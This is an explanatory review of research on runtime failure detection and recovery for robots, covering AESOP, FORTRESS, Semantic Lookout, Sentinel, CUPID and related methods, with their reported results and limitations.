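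A longer plan would help if the drone could slow down or hover for long enough. For the hardware test, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was faster but less accurate. They sent it 500 trial queries and set the permitted wait at 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95% of them. They also lengthened the plan to 10 seconds and kept the drone's speed below 1 metre per second. They could still expect one query in twenty to exceed the permitted wait, a case the theorem doesn't cover, but none did during the flights.

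The real drone behaved as intended. When another drone was already on the red landing box, it pulled back and landed on the blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it went to the holding zone. It slowed down when it detected a keyboard on the ground, which it had not encountered before, and landed normally after the language model classified the keyboard as harmless. The demonstrations covered a few scenarios and relied on an external motion-capture system to track the drone's position. The team had also set the alarm threshold partly with recordings that included new objects, so the test depended to some extent on example anomalies.

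All these figures are for language models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models would probably make better judgements, but they are not necessarily faster, because many produce long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### FORTRESS

AESOP also needs someone to define the recovery sets in advance. An engineer can mark a roof as a landing place, but the roof may be on fire or full of people when it is needed. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced FORTRESS, which finds landing places and routes to them during the flight. It does the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong, so it only has to do quick calculations after an alarm.

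During normal flight, a vision-language model receives a camera image and a phrase such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and marks suitable points in the image. The drone converts these into positions in space and stores them. A second model lists general dangers that the surroundings might contain, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". FORTRESS embeds each danger φ and measures how far a description with embedding *e* is from it:

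d(e, φ) = 1 − (e · e_φ) / (‖e‖ ‖e_φ‖).

It then sets a distance threshold for each danger so that a chosen share of known safe descriptions, such as 95%, lies at least that far from it. Anything closer counts as unsafe. In a test with the four-legged robot ANYmal in a room under construction, "person" and "ladder" were each acceptable, but "person on a ladder" was too close to "Worker Injury".

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, a planner searches for a path that keeps a fixed distance from everything unsafe and leads to one of the stored landing places. If it finds none, it tries the next place. On the drone's computer, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the planner 1.28 seconds on average. The preparatory queries took about 4 to 16 seconds each, but the drone could make them during normal flight.

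Ganai and colleagues compared this way of recognising danger with asking a reasoning model directly. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and safe descriptions classified correctly. FORTRESS reached 97% on invented scenes for boats, 90% on invented scenes for cars and 90% on ANYmal's real observations. The best reasoning models reached 83%, 86% and 87% on the same tests. Each FORTRESS figure comes from a different embedding model, the one that did best on that test. The best model for boats scored 73% on ANYmal's data, and the best model for ANYmal's data scored 72% on boats. An engineer has to choose an embedding model before knowing which works best, so the practical advantage is smaller than these figures suggest.

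In CARLA, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time, and failed only when every roof had something unsafe on it. A fallback planner based on AESOP flew close to hazards such as a rooftop party, because it avoided collisions but ignored what the objects were. The team had modified it to use FORTRESS's landing places and planner, so the comparison shows the value of recognising dangerous places but doesn't test AESOP as published. Another method kept clear of every object it detected and often found no route. In a room with model buildings, a real drone avoided a roof on fire, one under construction and one with parked vehicles, and landed on a roof garden.

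FORTRESS lacks an important part of AESOP's guarantee. AESOP always keeps a safe path ready, but FORTRESS does not ensure that one exists when the alarm goes off. The FORTRESS paper proves only that if the planner finds a path and the drone follows it closely enough, the drone will reach its goal without entering any region marked as unsafe. FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm and on phrases that engineers wrote to describe suitable landing places. The two methods look complementary, but the paper does not combine them.

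### Judging the choice itself on boats

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether the model chooses a sensible action, a question AESOP's theorem leaves open. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology led the project, with Sinha, Ganai and Pavone as co-authors, so it is a successor to AESOP rather than an outside check. It concerns a boat that has met something unusual and must behave safely until a human operator on shore takes over. Under draft international rules for autonomous ships, the operator must be able to override the boat at any time.

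The system, Semantic Lookout, draws up to 15 short, numbered paths across open water on the camera image. A vision-language model picks one of them or tells the boat to hold its position. The boat also holds its position if the query fails or times out. This is a simple way to handle late answers, which AESOP's paper had left to future work, but staying put may be wrong if a nearby boat is on fire.

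The team tested models from 2025 on 40 harbour scenes with diver flags, people in the water, fires or warning signs, using an image generator to add the fires and signs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best system, which took a majority vote over three GPT-5 queries, chose an acceptable action in 68% of scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 45%, and always taking the rightmost path in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the system's advantage is likely but not certain.

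People did not accept the system's action in about a third of the scenes. The models were usually better at describing the hazard and a suitable response in words than at choosing a particular path, and they had the most trouble with small diver flags and distant swimmers. The best system's queries took about 16 seconds each. The quickest good models took 6 to 7 seconds and gave descriptions nearly as accurate as those from the slowest.

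Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on a real boat near a diver flag. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, and the operators then took control and docked safely. A person triggered the alert each time, so the trial tested the choice of path and the handover but not the fast detector that is supposed to start the process.

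## Detecting failures of learned policies and repairing their training data

The drones and boats described so far had a separate controller that planned their routes, so a monitor only had to detect when the controller needed a new goal. Many recent robot arms instead use a single neural network, called the policy, to turn camera images into arm movements. Engineers train the policy to reproduce human demonstrations, a method called imitation learning.

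Most of what the earlier monitors relied on is missing or unreliable with learned policies. Fallback-Safe MPC needs a limit on the error in a position estimate, but a learned policy may never produce one. An unfamiliar image is weak evidence of trouble, because these policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. It is also weak evidence if the policy could produce several different movements, because a good policy will pass an obstacle on either side if people did so in its training data.

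### Sentinel

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which runs two detectors in parallel, one for erratic movement and one for lack of progress, and stops the robot if either raises an alarm.

The team used diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a short sequence of movements. In one task the policy plans 16 steps, carries out the first 8 and then plans 16 more. The last 8 steps of the old plan therefore cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, and in familiar conditions the two should roughly agree. A single pair of plans might differ by chance, so the detector draws up to 256 plans each time and compares the two groups. One of the distances it can use is the maximum mean discrepancy,

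D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where *E* is an average, *a* and *a′* come from the old group, *b* and *b′* from the new one, and *k* is a similarity that is 1 for identical movements and falls towards 0 as they differ. If half of each group goes left and half goes right, D is about zero. If the old plans all go left and the new ones all go right, D is close to 2.

The detector, called STAC, adds up these distances over the run, so slight but constant jitter also counts. It raises the alarm when the total passes the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. In theory, this limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs under the same conditions. The team used 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only 10 on the real robot. By the same arithmetic as for Fallback-Safe MPC's alarm, 10 runs can't guarantee a limit below about 9%. STAC has no guarantee about missed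 failures, because that would require recordings of failures too.

STAC can't detect failures in which the policy consistently does the wrong thing. To catch these, Sentinel sends a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model writes questions about the video, answers them and then classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency.

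They tested Sentinel on four tasks:

- PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place;
- Close Box, in which two simulated robots fold down the lids of a box;
- Cover Object, in which two simulated robots cover a box with a blanket;
- Push Chair, in which a real robot pushes a chair under a table.

They changed the objects' sizes or starting positions to cause failures. They compared STAC with detectors that measured how unfamiliar the images were, how much the policy's outputs varied, or how well a diffusion model could reconstruct its actions. On PushT, only STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90%. On Close Box with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded 41% of the time, but every detector based on image similarity raised an alarm in all of those successful runs, while STAC did so in 7%. Two of the diffusion-based detectors came within two percentage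 points of STAC's overall accuracy on this task, so STAC's advantage is clearest where several movements are acceptable.

The table gives the share of failures each detector caught, followed by its false alarm rate.

| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Cover Object, failures of progress | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
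| Push Chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

Agia and colleagues report that the two detectors together caught 18% more failures than either alone. The benefit depends on the task. On the Close Box test in the table, the second detector caught almost no additional failures and doubled the false alarms, so overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The Push Chair result is encouraging but comes from only ten failures and ten successes.

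The choice of vision-language model also mattered. GPT-4o worked well on Close Box but raised false alarms on 95% of successful Cover Object runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best on Cover Object but raised false alarms on 65% of successful Close Box runs. The team used whichever model suited the task, and an engineer with a new task would have to find out which model works best. These are 2024 models, and newer ones would probably be more consistent.

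### Later monitors

The first serious challenge to STAC came from the Toyota Research Institute, two of whose researchers later co-wrote *CUPID*. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on successful runs and compared the networks' scores with STAC's. Their best score measures how poorly the current observation fits the successful runs. Its alarm threshold changes during a run, because a score that is normal near the end may be a sign of failure at the start.

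Across 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation, this score came first at least nine times and STAC four times. On average, STAC also raised its alarms after a successful run would have finished. This is probably due in part to its fixed threshold: a run that goes wrong early triggers no alarm until its total exceeds that of nearly every complete successful run. Each STAC check took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the new score, and Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their real-robot tests because it was too slow. They drew 256 plans for every check, whereas Agia and colleagues had needed only 32 in the two-robot tasks, so the speed comparison is a little unfair to STAC. Xu and colleagues also left out the vision-language model, so their results count against STAC but don't show how well Sentinel works as a whole.

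STAC has another weakness when a policy settles on one of several good options. If half the old plans pass an obstacle on the left and all the new plans do, the distance jumps although nothing is wrong. Römer, Kobras and colleagues make this criticism in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and propose FIPER, which raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the planned movements are unusually scattered. They report earlier and more accurate warnings than existing methods in five environments. FIPER should raise fewer false alarms than Sentinel, which needs only one of its detectors to react. But a policy that confidently puts the blanket in the wrong place shows little scatter, so FIPER would probably miss the failure.

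Sentinel detects failures as they happen but does not predict them, a limitation its paper acknowledges. *ActProbe* (2026) aims to predict them by estimating the chance of failure at each step from the policy's planned movements alone, without drawing extra samples. It raised alarms before a failure was visible, and the strongest competitor in its tests was another detector, SAFE. Sentinel's division of failures into two kinds still seems useful, but STAC no longer looks like the best detector for the first kind.

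### RoboMonkey

Choosing among many possible actions can also help a robot avoid a mistake. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) draws several actions from a policy, generates more like them, and uses a second model with seven billion parameters to choose the best. The paper gives Sinha, Agia and Foutter equal credit behind Kwok, the first author.

The policy was OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns an image and a written instruction into movements. On a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, with 40 trials for each method. In simulations of familiar tasks, it raised the rate by 9 points, but only to 47.5%. The system made about 1.5 decisions a second on a powerful graphics processor, which is slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

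### Influence functions and CUPID

None of these methods changes the policy, so a robot that fails once will probably fail the same way again. *CUPID* looks for the cause in the demonstrations used to train the policy. Every demonstration shows a person completing the task, but some may still make the trained robot worse, for example by showing a technique that works only under certain conditions.

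The obvious way to measure the effect of one demonstration is to remove it, train the policy again and see how well it performs. With 300 demonstrations, this means training 300 policies. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained policy. Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss ℓ over all the examples. If one example *z* receives a slightly larger weight ε, the best parameters move slightly. The influence of *z* on a measure of performance *f* is the rate at which *f* changes as ε increases from zero:

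df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

The vector −∇ℓ is the direction in which changing the parameters reduces the loss on *z* fastest. *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, measures how steeply the loss over the whole dataset rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by ∇f converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in performance.

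For a robot, the natural choice of *f* is *J*, the average result when a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. But *J* depends on how real objects slide and fall, so nobody can calculate its derivative directly. CUPID instead uses a standard technique from reinforcement learning. It calculates how each movement in a demonstration changed the probability of each movement in a recorded test run, adds up these effects, and multiplies the sum by +1 if the run succeeded or −1 if it failed. The demonstration's score is the average over all the test runs, adjusted for length. A demonstration therefore scores well if it made the movements in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely.

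The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current dataset and record some test runs, with their outcomes.
2. Calculate a score for every demonstration.
3. Remove the *k* demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add the *k* with the highest scores from a new collection.
4. Train the policy again on the new dataset.

In this example with invented numbers, a robot has learned to hang up cups from 100 demonstrations. It succeeds in two of four test runs. The table shows how much three of the demonstrations encouraged (+) or discouraged (−) the robot's movements in each run.

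| Demonstration | Run 1 (success) | Run 2 (success) | Run 3 (failure) | Run 4 (failure) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, grips the handle | +3 | +2 | −2 | −3 | +2.5 |
| B, grips the rim | −3 | −2 | +1 | +4 | −2.5 |
| C, approaches slowly | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The score for B is (−3 − 2 − 1 − 4)/4 = −2.5, because the signs of the two failed runs are reversed. Removing one demonstration changes *J* by about minus its score divided by the size of the dataset, so removing B should raise *J* by 2.5/100 = 0.025. Since *J* runs from −1 to 1, the success rate would rise by 1.25 percentage points. Removing A should lower *J* by the same amount, and removing C should not change it.

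These estimates are rough, especially for several demonstrations at once. CUPID adds up their separate effects, but if two demonstrations are nearly identical, the robot may still succeed when either one is removed from the training data and fail when both are. For diffusion policies, CUPID also uses a substitute for the probability of a movement, which is too hard to calculate. But CUPID only has to rank the demonstrations. In simulation, the ranking stabilized after 25 to 50 test runs on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on the hardest.

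### Where curation helped and where it did harm

Agia, Sinha and their coauthors tested CUPID on three simulated tasks from RoboMimic, a standard benchmark, with 300 demonstrations each. The demonstrations varied in quality, which the benchmark labels. CUPID's policies matched or beat those from DemInf, a method that selects for quality, even though DemInf kept demonstrations with higher quality labels. A variant called CUPID-Quality, which also penalises demonstrations with erratic influence scores, did best overall. On Transport, a difficult two-armed task, it beat the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the demonstrations.

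The other two simulated tasks show how much the benefit depends on the dataset. On Lift, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, and a policy trained on all of them already succeeded every time. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. An engineer can't tell beforehand which kind of dataset they have, and CUPID doesn't choose *k* for them.

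The team then tried three tasks on a real Franka arm, using 25 test runs to score the demonstrations and another 25 to test each new policy. The first task was to tie a rope in a figure of eight, and CUPID raised the success rate by 38% on average.

In the second task, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. Of the 120 demonstrations, 80 showed the box being slid and 40 showed it being picked up first. The team then secretly changed how the weight was distributed inside the box so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every time. After curation, the robot picked the box up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. DemInf and CUPID-Quality, the variant that had done best in simulation, did badly on this task. They rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations lower in quality, so the resulting policy still slid the box.

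The third task was to take a book off a shelf, pulling it sideways if it stood alone and upwards if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the sideways pull, so the policy tended to pull sideways whenever the background was white. CUPID reduced this bias, and the success rate rose from 44% to 84%. Even with only 25 runs, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, though smaller differences between methods could easily be.

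### Computing cost

Calculating the scores takes about as much computing as training the policy, and the engineer must then retrain the policy. This is manageable for a small policy but not for a large one trained on many tasks. *CUPID* partly addresses this by choosing the data with a small policy and using them to train a large one. This improved π₀, a large vision-language-action model, on both tasks the team tried, apparently because some demonstrations are bad for any policy.

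Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate group based mainly in Shanghai, made the calculation practical for π₀ itself in *ATHENA*. A CUPID-style calculation on 50 tasks would have taken about 8,055 GPU-hours, or 11 months on one GPU. ATHENA reduces this to 25.7 hours by compressing the gradients and approximating the matrix *H*.

In simulation, training on half the demonstrations instead of all of them raised the average success rate only slightly, from 29.4% to 30.3%. The gain was larger on real robots. Training on the two thirds of the demonstrations chosen by ATHENA gave a 68% success rate over 150 trials, compared with 60% for the full dataset and 50% for a random two thirds. The comparison with random removal matters most because it suggests that ATHENA's scores identify useful demonstrations.

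### The argument of the 2026 talk

In the abstract of his May 2026 talk, published by Stanford University, Sinha uses this work to argue that robots need ways to detect when they have become unreliable, intervene safely and improve from the experience. Language models help with detection, AESOP helps with intervention, and tracing failures to training examples helps with improvement. The goal is "systems that know what they can and cannot do".

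The argument is persuasive because each part is much less useful alone. An alarm hardly helps a drone with nowhere to land, and a drone that always lands safely but never improves may abandon the same delivery every day. The 2022 position paper had already listed most of this as research tasks.

Detection, intervention and repair have yet to be combined, however. AESOP detects problems and intervenes but doesn't repair the model that caused them. Sentinel can only intervene by stopping the robot, which may not be safe if its arm is holding a pan of hot oil. CUPID requires a record of which runs failed. Sentinel's alarms could perhaps provide this, but neither paper tests the combination.

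CUPID can also only choose among existing demonstrations. It could repair the box-tucking policy because 40 of the 120 demonstrations showed the robot how to pick the box up. If all 120 had shown sliding, choosing among them would not have helped.
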